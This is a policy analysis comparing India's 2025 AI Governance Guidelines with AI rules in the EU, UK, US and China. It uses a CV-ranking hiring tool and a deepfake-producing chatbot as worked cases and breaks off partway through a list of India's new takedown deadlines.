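# India's AI Governance Guidelines compared with the rules of the EU, the UK, the US and China

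## What India's guidelines say and what force they have

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a non-binding policy framework that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published on 5 November 2025. They consist of seven principles, a long set of recommendations to government and two pages of advice for companies and regulators. They start from the view that India's existing laws can deal with many of the risks of AI. The European Union has passed a statute specifically for AI and China has issued binding rules for particular technologies, while the UK and the US have relied more on existing regulators and voluntary standards.

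India's position has also changed since the guidelines were published, so any description of it needs a date. In February 2026 the government adopted binding rules on AI-generated content, and in October 2026 the responsible minister said that a law on AI was now needed.

### Who wrote the Guidelines

Work on the guidelines began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. That group formed a subcommittee on AI governance, whose members included Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft in January 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation on report*, extended the deadline for comments by a month, to 27 February.

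The number of responses to the public consultation is uncertain. According to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI Governance Guidelines Development completed*, a minister told the lower house of parliament on 19 March 2025 that the ministry had received over 100 suggestions. The final document reports more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. The ministry may have counted different things on the two occasions.

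In July 2025 MeitY appointed an eleven-member committee under Ravindran to review the comments and write the final text, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Most members were officials; the others included Rahul Matthan, a partner in the law firm Trilegal, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software-industry think tank iSPIRT. The guidelines list Kalika Bali as an adviser to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, while the launch announcement, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), lists Bali as a researcher at Microsoft. Nobody on the committee came from a trade union, a consumer body or a civil-liberties group.

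### The four comparators, as the committee saw them

The committee's mandate included studying developments abroad, and Annexure 2 of the Guidelines is a table with a few lines on each of thirteen jurisdictions. The committee describes the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act as a statute that sorts systems by risk and places stringent requirements on high-risk applications. In the UK, it says, existing regulators apply five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability) in their own fields. It describes a "pro-innovation approach" in the US that emphasises infrastructure and competitiveness, alongside some executive orders and voluntary instruments such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. China, it says, regulates specific technologies and problems, including algorithmic recommendations and generative AI, and has added national standards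 and labelling rules.

These four entries are brief summaries from November 2025. They omit the penalties companies face for breaking the rules, which account for much of the practical difference between the four systems. On paper, India's design is closest to the UK's, because both leave AI to sector regulators, the bodies that already supervise a single field such as banking or telecoms.

### Seven sutras and six pillars

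The principles of the Guidelines come from Indian finance. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, proposed seven "sutras" (a Sanskrit word for concise guiding statements) for AI in the financial sector. Ravindran's committee adapted them for use in every sector:

- Trust is the Foundation: without trust, the benefits of AI will not reach people at scale.
- People First: humans should keep final control of AI systems as far as possible.
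- Innovation over Restraint: governance should encourage people to adopt AI and innovate responsibly.
- Fairness and Equity: outcomes should not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
- Accountability: responsibility should follow a company's function, the risk of harm and the care it took.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get clear explanations, to the extent technically feasible.
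- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of faults and use resources sparingly.

Innovation over Restraint, the most distinctive of these sutras, gives responsible innovation priority over cautionary restraint "all other things being equal". Read literally, this condition limits the sutra to choices between courses that carry the same risk. It offers a regulator no guidance when one course is more dangerous than the other, which must be the usual case. The government's summary of 15 February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), includes the condition in the full wording of the sutra but omits it from the "key takeaways" at the top.

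After the sutras, the guidelines make recommendations under six "pillars": infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Much of this is industrial policy. The committee counts subsidised computing power as governance (the state was offering more than 38,000 graphics processors by August 2025), along with shared datasets, training for officials and tax rebates for small firms that buy certified AI products. It argues that developers cannot test a system for fairness in Indian conditions without Indian data and the computers to run the tests.

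### How the framework is meant to work

The Guidelines start from existing law. A person who uses a deepfake to impersonate somebody can face charges under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent comes under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Annexure 4 of the Guidelines matches other harms, such as discrimination in hiring, to the statutes that cover them.

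The committee acknowledged gaps in existing law. The Information Technology Act defines "intermediary" broadly enough to include cyber cafes, but it is unclear how the definition applies to systems that generate their own content. Intermediaries have immunity for unlawful material that other people post, and the committee thought this protection would probably not extend to many generative systems. The data protection Act was not yet in force when the Guidelines came out, because the government had not issued the rules to implement it.

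Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank for lenders and the Securities and Exchange Board for the stock market, are responsible for enforcement. The Guidelines give them advice but no new powers. They advise regulators to prioritise real and present harm, choose the least burdensome instrument that will work, and avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless the regulators judge them necessary. The committee also called for "timely and consistent" enforcement of applicable laws. This is a demanding request because, as the committee acknowledged elsewhere, India has limited regulatory capacity and no single regulator responsible for emerging technologies.

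For risks that existing law does not reach, the committee relies mainly on voluntary measures. It asks companies to adopt codes of practice and technical standards, publish transparency reports and set up a channel for complaints. This is soft law, meaning principles, standards and commitments that a company can ignore without penalty. The committee proposes incentives instead:

- access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision and with some legal immunity;
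- public certification or endorsement;
- technical help with compliance;
- venture capital for firms that take a responsible approach.

It also hopes that competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees will keep watch.

A national database of AI incidents would then show where harm occurs. It would draw on local databases that regulators and other authorised bodies keep in a common format. Companies could report in confidence and without fear of penalties. Analysts would look for patterns, and policymakers would use the results to build a risk classification suited to India. The committee's aim of basing Indian rules on Indian evidence is sensible. But a company that has no duty to report, and may embarrass itself by doing so, has little reason to report, and harms that nobody reports will not count as evidence for a binding rule.

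As a last step, the government may turn some voluntary measures into mandatory baseline requirements as the industry matures, and sector regulators would enforce them. The committee did not specify what would trigger this, such as a number of incidents, a degree of harm or a date. It suggested only that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months, which would mean between August and November 2026 if counted from the guidelines' publication.

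The government has at times described the Guidelines in stronger terms than their text supports. Its statement to the upper house of parliament on 19 December 2025 was headlined *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (Press Information Bureau, 2025). In the same statement, the government acknowledges that the Guidelines rely on existing laws and create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. Both claims can be true only if existing laws restrict high-risk AI. A company faces limits if a statute or a regulator's rule already covers its risky system, but for systems not already covered, the Guidelines add nothing that a court or regulator could enforce.

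### Building the rule into the software

Besides regulators and persuasion, the committee had in mind a techno-legal approach, which builds a legal requirement into the design of a system so that the software enforces it. The Guidelines link this to India's digital public infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange. Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the instant payment network, already operate at the scale of the whole population, so a safeguard in their design can reach a very large number of people at once. The idea had advocates on the committee, and the Guidelines cite an essay by Matthan and an explainer from Sharma's iSPIRT.

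The document's example is "DEPA for AI Training". DEPA, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, is an Indian system for sharing data by permission, first used in finance. A consent token represents a person's agreement to share records, and the system shares the data on the basis of that token. DEPA for AI Training would apply the same approach to developing models. Personal data would enter the training process through privacy-preserving mechanisms, and auditors could more easily check how developers had used it.

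The committee admits that privacy-enhancing technologies can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that the architecture can do little about a model's effects once training is over. For example, a consent token can show whether a developer may use a patient's records, but not whether the finished model gives that patient a fair result. For such questions, the committee relies on bias audits, transparency requirements and sector-specific regulation of high-risk uses.

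It also advises regulators to use techno-legal tools in areas where a policy is already in place. This matters to the question of whether India needs a law, because these tools may make a rule easier to apply, but they can enforce it only after somebody has decided what it requires.

### What exists so far

The Guidelines' action plan sorts tasks into short, medium and long term but gives no dates. The government acted first on the institutions. In April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, its version of the coordinating body the committee had proposed. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* describes it as the top inter-ministerial body on AI, responsible for coordinating policy across ministries and sector regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee followed within days, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy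 expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

The Group is closer to the cabinet than the committee proposed. The committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair and wanted the telecoms, competition, data protection and financial regulators among the members. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, as chair and the Principal Scientific Adviser as an ordinary member. It also lists the chief economic adviser and a representative of the national security secretariat, but no sector regulators, although they are responsible for enforcement.

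Progress on the practical tools is harder to see. The government's February 2026 summary still listed most of them as recommendations.

| Proposal | Place in the action plan | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Short term | Set up in April 2026 under a longer name |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Short term | Set up in April 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute | Already in existence in November 2025 | Exists; the committee asked for adequate resources |
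| Indian risk classification | Short term | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
| Circular listing the laws that apply to AI | Short term | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
| National incident database | Groundwork in the short term, operation in the medium term | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Medium term | Still a recommendation in February 2026 |
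| New laws for emerging risks | Long term | Consultation paper promised in October 2026, then delayed |

### From "no separate law" to a promised one

The government's position has changed most in the last row of the table. In November 2025 the committee wrote that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", but qualified this with "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks". The December statement to parliament kept the first qualification.

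However, on 29 April 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the new Group was set to argue for a unified legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots. MeitY had announced the Group about two weeks earlier.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. His remarks, reported in Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), focused on safety and deepfakes but did not yet clearly commit to a statute. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI, called for "a techno-legal solution" and placed the primary responsibility for tackling risks on industry. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports that on 23 October he said the risks had crossed a threshold and it was time for a law.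 The paper was now due in the "coming weeks".

Formally, this does not contradict the Guidelines, because the committee had tied its conclusion to the risks at the time and left room for new laws in the long term. But the position moved from "not needed" to "needed" in less than a year, which is unexpectedly fast. The route is also unexpected, because the committee had planned for evidence from incidents and experience with voluntary measures to build the case for binding rules. Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), and he set out no draft obligations.

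On 8 October he had promised the consultation paper within a month, but on 6 December 2026 Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was still outstanding and that the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in AI models. Until the paper appears, no official text shows whether the government has in mind a general statute like the EU's, a narrower law on deepfakes and safety, or amendments to the Information Technology Act.

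## A job-screening tool under EU, UK and Indian rules

Suppose a software company sells a private employer a program that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter interviews the top ten, and the applicant in fortieth place gets a rejection email. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* illustrate bias with this kind of harm, a decision about future employment that rests on inaccurate data and costs somebody a livelihood. The software company's and the employer's duties to the applicant differ a good deal between the EU, the UK and India.

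### Why the EU treats the tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers based on the harm they could do, and each tier carries different duties. It bans a few practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, with narrow exceptions. High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. Companies that offer chatbots mainly have to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on most other software, such as spam filters.

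A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes education, credit, policing and employment, and point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection. These systems are included because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, according to the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of official examples. A program trained on a firm's past hiring decisions can reproduce the prejudices of the people who made them.

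In the Commission's examples, a ranking tool is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt, as is one that checks a lawyer's registration with the bar association. The text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) never allows the exemption for a listed system that profiles individuals. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, which covers the Commission's draft guidelines.

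The EU's rules may also apply directly to a foreign company that uses a recruitment tool to assess candidates based in the EU, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. An Indian company could therefore have to meet them when assessing candidates in Berlin but not in Bengaluru.

### What the vendor and the employer must do

Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops the tool and puts it on the market. In the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke sets it out, the provider must:

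1. identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep reviewing them for as long as the tool is in use;
2. use training and test data that represent the people the tool will rank, and examine the data for bias;
3. test the tool before release, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance;
4. write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and give employers instructions that state how accurate the tool is;
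5. design the tool so that a recruiter can understand, override or stop it;
6. run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the tool;
7. keep the documents for ten years, and correct or withdraw the tool if it turns out to break the rules.

Testing for bias can require data that a company normally may not use, such as applicants' ethnicity. The Act permits the use of such data under strict conditions, including that no other data would be adequate for the test and that the company deletes the sensitive data afterwards.

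The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment in step 6 itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently require outside assessors, according to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act. The first outsider to examine a ranking tool may therefore be a national market surveillance authority, after the tool has gone on sale.

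The employer, which the Act calls the "deployer", has a shorter list of duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to a trained person with real authority. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist the decision.

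A private employer does not normally have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. According to a commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, that duty covers public authorities and firms that assess creditworthiness or insurance prices. But an employer can become a provider, and must then complete all seven steps, if it sells the tool under its own name or turns a general-purpose system into one for ranking applicants. A personnel department that sets up an ordinary chatbot to sort CVs could therefore become a provider.

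### Fines and dates

Under *Article 99* of the Act, a company that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion, the ceiling is 3%, or €60 million. For banned practices, the ceiling is €35 million or 7%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined at most €3 million, down from €15 million before the amendment.

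None of the provider's or employer's duties described above applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

The amended Act also exempts ranking tools lawfully put on the market before December 2027 from the duties until their design changes significantly, and vendors can keep selling the same model in the meantime. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Vendors update software often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

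### What a rejected applicant in the EU can do

The remedies chapter of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The right to an explanation matters more to someone who does not know why they were turned down. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even if a human took part. The EU's general data protection law restricts only solely automated decisions.

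It is doubtful whether an applicant could use this right in December 2026. The amending regulation left the right's start date at 2 August 2026, but the right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027.

National equality bodies will be able to help applicants, because the amended Act lets them obtain a tool's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. Until the new duties start, the EU also governs hiring tools mostly through laws that were not written for AI. Applicants have to rely on data protection law and on the EU's equality directives, which already forbid private employers to discriminate in recruitment.

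### The UK: general laws that already apply

The UK's settled approach is to combine non-binding AI principles with existing law. The five principles its regulators apply (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability) come from a March 2023 government white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The binding duties come from data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces, and from the Equality Act 2010. Individuals enforce the Act in employment tribunals, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce it through investigations.

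Before using the ranking tool, an employer must normally carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it processes and how it will reduce those risks. Nobody has to approve the tool, but the Information Commissioner can investigate later and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2024 the Commissioner audited several providers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations, after finding that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and others guessed gender or ethnicity from a candidate's name.

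The Equality Act applies to private employers and protects applicants on nine grounds, including sex, race, religion, age and disability. It also covers indirect discrimination, which is the most likely problem with a ranking tool. If the tool puts women at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, the employer must show that using it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Once an applicant produces facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it.

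An applicant still has to find those facts. Data protection law gives people access to their own data, and further rights if no human was meaningfully involved in a significant decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for companies to make decisions this way, but they must tell the person, hear their objections and let them ask for human intervention. An employer avoids these extra duties if its recruiter genuinely considers each ranking. The EU's right to an explanation will apply even then.

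In July 2024 the UK government also said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but no such law was in place two years later. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which surveys policy up to 15 August 2026, still describes the UK as relying on existing sectoral regulators. Such a law would in any case do little for a rejected applicant, because a CV-ranking program is not one of the most capable general-purpose models.

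### India: four statutes and many gaps

India's Guidelines also rely on existing law. Annexure 4 lists four statutes against "discrimination in hiring decisions using AI recruitment tools" but does not explain whom they protect or how they would apply.

| Statute | Whom it protects in hiring | Does it bind private employers? |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 | Disabled people | In part. The specific ban on discrimination in employment covers government establishments. Private ones must publish an equal opportunity policy and come under a more general clause |
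| Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 | Transgender people | Yes, and it mentions recruitment expressly |
| Code on Wages, 2019 | People facing sex discrimination in recruitment for the same or similar work | Yes |
| Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989 | Members of the castes and tribes that the constitution singles out for protection | Yes, but through criminal offences such as imposing an economic boycott |

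None of the four requires anyone to test a hiring tool before using it or to explain a rejection. They also leave many people without a claim, including an applicant whom the tool marks down for being Muslim or for being 55. The constitution forbids religious discrimination in public employment, but this does not bind private companies.

The gap on religion matters because there is evidence that some private employers in India discriminate against Muslim applicants. In a study published in 2007, Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell answered private companies' job advertisements in India with equally qualified applications under different names. Applicants with Muslim names or names associated with Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable, were less likely to get a positive reply than applicants with high-caste Hindu names. A tool trained on decisions like these could repeat the pattern.

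Even the groups that the statutes cover would find them hard to use against software. The 1989 Act is a criminal law aimed mainly at deliberate acts by individuals, and a prosecutor would struggle to fit a statistical pattern in a program's rankings into its list of offences. The Code on Wages would better suit a woman who suspects that the tool favours men. It came fully into force only on 21 November 2025, sixteen days after the Guidelines were published, although an older statute contained a similar rule. To use the Code, she would first have to find out that a program had ranked her, and no Indian law obliges the employer to tell her.

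The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will help applicants a little. The government issued the Act's implementing rules in November 2025, shortly after the Guidelines. The rules set up the Data Protection Board first. The provisions on consent managers (intermediaries through which people give and withdraw consent) take effect after a year, and the main duties on companies after eighteen months, in May 2027. An employer will then have to make sure that personal data are complete and accurate if it is likely to use them to make a decision about someone. Applicants will be able to ask for a summary of their data and have errors corrected, but the Act gives them no right to an explanation or human review.

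India's nearest equivalent to testing in advance is a duty to check that algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. This duty applies only to "significant data fiduciaries", organisations the government designates based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. A large job portal might qualify, but most employers will not.

It is also unclear who would do the checking. The Guidelines leave enforcement to sector regulators, and hiring has no regulator of its own. Their list of responsible bodies includes regulators for banking, securities, insurance and telecoms, and ministries from agriculture to external affairs, but not the labour ministry. The committee calls the list illustrative, so the omission may be an oversight, but a rejected applicant still has no obvious place to complain.

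That leaves the committee's list of voluntary measures. The most relevant to a ranking tool are algorithmic audits and a standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems, published by the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body. A conscientious employer could use these to do much of what the EU will require.

### Should India adopt risk tiers?

The committee is open to sorting systems by risk and accepts that high-risk uses in fields such as health and finance may need additional safeguards. It counts threats to livelihood among the harms regulators should prioritise, and a hiring tool plainly affects livelihoods. The disagreement is over what should make a system high-risk and whether binding duties should follow. The committee wants India's classification to reflect "real-world evidence of harm" and is wary of compliance-heavy rules.

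There are good reasons for this. A list copied from the EU would reflect European concerns, and a bias test designed there is unlikely to check whether a program penalises surnames that reveal caste. The seven steps also cost money, and a start-up has fewer customers than a large vendor to spread the cost over. If the rules discourage employers from using software, human recruiters will screen applicants instead, and they may be no fairer, as Thorat and Attewell found.

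The obvious objection is that people have to be harmed before the rules arrive. With hiring tools, that harm may never come to light, because rejected applicants see only their own result and usually do not know that software was involved. The employer sees everyone's results but has no duty to look for a pattern. The committee hesitates to require testing, logging and telling applicants, although these would produce much of the evidence it wants.

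Testing can find such problems early. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had dropped an experimental recruiting program after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The committee also notes that the Reserve Bank's committee advised financial regulators to tolerate a first or one-off error. Such tolerance may be reasonable for a bank's chatbot, but a single fault in a ranking tool can affect every applicant to every company that uses it.

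Both sides can cite the EU's experience. The EU says it delayed its rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. If the EU could not prepare these in time, India, with its limited regulatory capacity, has reason to be cautious about passing a similar statute before its institutions are ready. The exemption for older tools also shows that a strict law can be weakened considerably before anyone has to comply with it.

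The EU postponed the duties but did not drop them. Recruitment is still in Annex III, and the delay was due to issues with standards and authorities, not a finding that hiring tools are safer than lawmakers had thought. When the Commission revises Annex III, it must consider the harm a type of system has already caused, but also how many people it could affect, how much they depend on the outcome and whether they can avoid it. A regulator using those criteria could act on hiring tools before a scandal occurred in India.

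On balance, the delays are a better argument against the EU's full set of duties than against tiers. India could put hiring tools in a higher tier and require only that vendors test for bias before release and that employers tell applicants when they use such a tool. Neither requirement would need a new licensing authority or a network of outside assessors, although someone would have to enforce them.

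### How close India is to the UK

India's design is close to the UK's on paper, and neither country has a statute on AI in hiring, but an applicant ranked fortieth has less protection in India. In the UK, that person can bring a claim against a private employer on any of nine grounds without proving intent, and the employer should have assessed the tool's risks before using it. In India, there are fewer grounds, the main data protection duties have not started, and most employers will not have to assess the risks even after those duties take effect.

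The UK can manage without an AI law for hiring largely because its older laws are broad. India's committee also chose to rely on existing laws, but India does not have the same ones, and the committee's proposed review of regulatory gaps would do well to start with this one. A general equality statute that covered private employers would help Indian job applicants more than restating the seven sutras, and it would also apply to recruiters who use no software.

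## A generative AI service under Chinese, US and Indian rules

India regulates hiring software through statutes that parliament wrote for other purposes, but it has had binding rules specifically for synthetic media since February 2026. These resemble China's rules more than one would expect from the Guidelines of November 2025. A hypothetical case shows how far the resemblance goes. A company wants to release a public chatbot that also makes images and video. Some weeks after the launch, a user makes a video in which a state politician seems to announce that the banks will close tomorrow, and posts it on a social network without saying it is fake.

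### Releasing the chatbot in China

China has no general AI law and regulates the chatbot mainly through three sets of rules. The deep synthesis provisions took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. Measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and measures on labelling in September 2025. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online speech.

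The generative AI measures, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), cover services for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company builds only for its own staff. A public service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which would include almost any popular chatbot, must go through a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

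China's algorithm rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch, so on paper filing is not a licence. In practice, the regulator tests chatbots first and publishes lists of those it has registered, so companies treat registration as approval. A February 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee gives an idea of the test. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in a forbidden set and no more than 5% of those in an acceptable set. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses anything sensitive.

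The company also has duties when it builds the model. Its training data and any model it builds on must come from lawful sources, and it needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information. It must work to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. If people tag the data by hand, the company must give them clear rules and training, and spot-check their work. It must also take steps against discrimination on grounds including faith and age.

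The chatbot's output must uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The measures ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, as well as obscenity and false information. A video calling for Taiwan's independence would break the rules even if it were accurately labelled.

Because the service makes video, it also comes under the deep synthesis rules, translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The company must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number, and review what they type in and what the system produces. It must also assess the security of any tool that generates faces or voices. If a user edits a real person's face, the company must prompt the user to tell that person and get their consent.

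A company that breaks the generative AI measures faces penalties under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also arrange technical measures against a chatbot run from abroad, which in practice means blocking it.

### When the fake video spreads in China

China's labelling rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can perceive, such as a notice on the opening screen of a video. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata (descriptive information inside the file) and records that the content is synthetic, which provider made it and a reference number. The rules encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. The regulator issued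 a mandatory technical standard at the same time, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*.

When the user uploads the bank video, the social network has to check the metadata. What it tells viewers depends on what it finds:

- if the file has an implicit label, the platform marks the video as synthetic;
- if there is no label but the user declares that AI made it, the platform marks it as possibly synthetic;
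- if there is neither, but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected synthetic.

The platform then adds its own name or code to the metadata so that the next platform can see where the video has been. The user has broken the rules by failing to declare the video. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge a label, or to supply tools for doing so. A user can lawfully get a video without a visible label by asking the provider, which must first explain the user's own duty to label it and then keep the logs for at least six months. The police could use those logs and the identity check to find whoever made the bank video.

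Once the chatbot company discovers the video, it must act promptly to dispel the false rumour, keep records and report to the regulator, in addition to meeting its labelling duties. The rules set no deadline in hours.

Fakes can reach a large audience before anyone corrects them. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos that used a cloned voice of Lei Jun, founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, to rant about traffic jams and holiday schedules, and that drew more than 120 million views. By September 2025 large companies had added labels. Zhipu AI's chatbot, for example, showed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). But somebody who makes a fake at home with open-source software can leave out both labels, and the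 platform then has to rely on detection.

### China's return to a general AI law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law with effect from 1 January 2026 and added an article on AI. Much of the article concerns state support for research, training data and computing power, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* also notes stronger ethical oversight and risk monitoring. The higher fines probably matter more to the chatbot company. The maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties has risen from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the result is serious, such as a large data leak. The new maximum is still small compared with the EU's fines, and the power to suspend a service is a greater threat to the company.

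In October 2025 Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the amendment as a shift away from a single AI law, which had stalled. But in the summer of 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up an AI law, as 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, said China would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports no timetable. Eleven days before Wang's statement, India's minister had said it was time for an AI law.

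### India's permission rule of March 2024

India briefly tried something like China's pre-release approval. On 1 March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory that told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "unreliable" or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Days earlier, ministers had objected to an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Start-ups and investors protested against the advisory, and the ministry's power to license models under the Information Technology Act was doubtful.

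A second advisory on 15 March dropped the permission requirement but kept the advice to warn users that such models could be wrong. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) uses the episode to support a wider complaint that rules issued by a single ministry without a vote in parliament are easy both to issue and to reverse.

Nothing has replaced the requirement. In December 2026 the company can release its chatbot in India without filing an algorithm or passing a security assessment.

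### India's labelling rules of February 2026

The company does have duties once people start making videos. MeitY amended its 2021 rules for intermediaries, the IT Rules, on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. Pattanaik calls the amendments India's first binding rules specific to AI.

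India's rules on AI-generated content apply to "synthetically generated information", which Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) describes as audio, visual or audio-visual content created or altered by artificial or algorithmic means. The content must also be realistic enough that people could mistake it for a real person or event. The chatbot's written answers therefore need no label. India TV's *Good-faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026) explains that routine edits that leave the meaning intact, such as colour correction or noise reduction, don't need one either.

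A service that lets people make synthetic media has to sort it into two groups, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*. The first is prohibited and includes sexual images of people who have not consented and deceptive depictions of real people or events. The bank video belongs in this group, so the company should have had technical measures to stop it. The service must identify everything else as synthetic with a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata. This is the techno-legal approach in practice, since the software applies the label as it makes the file. MeitY's October 2025 draft, described in Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, would have required visible labels to cover at least a tenth of the picture, but the ministry dropped that requirement.

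Large social networks, those with more than five million registered users in India, must ask people whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the content. All intermediaries also have much less time to remove unlawful material. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, lists these changes:

- 3 hours instead of 36 to obey a removal order from a court or the government;
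- 2 hours instead of 24 to act on a complaint about nudity, sexual content or morphed images;
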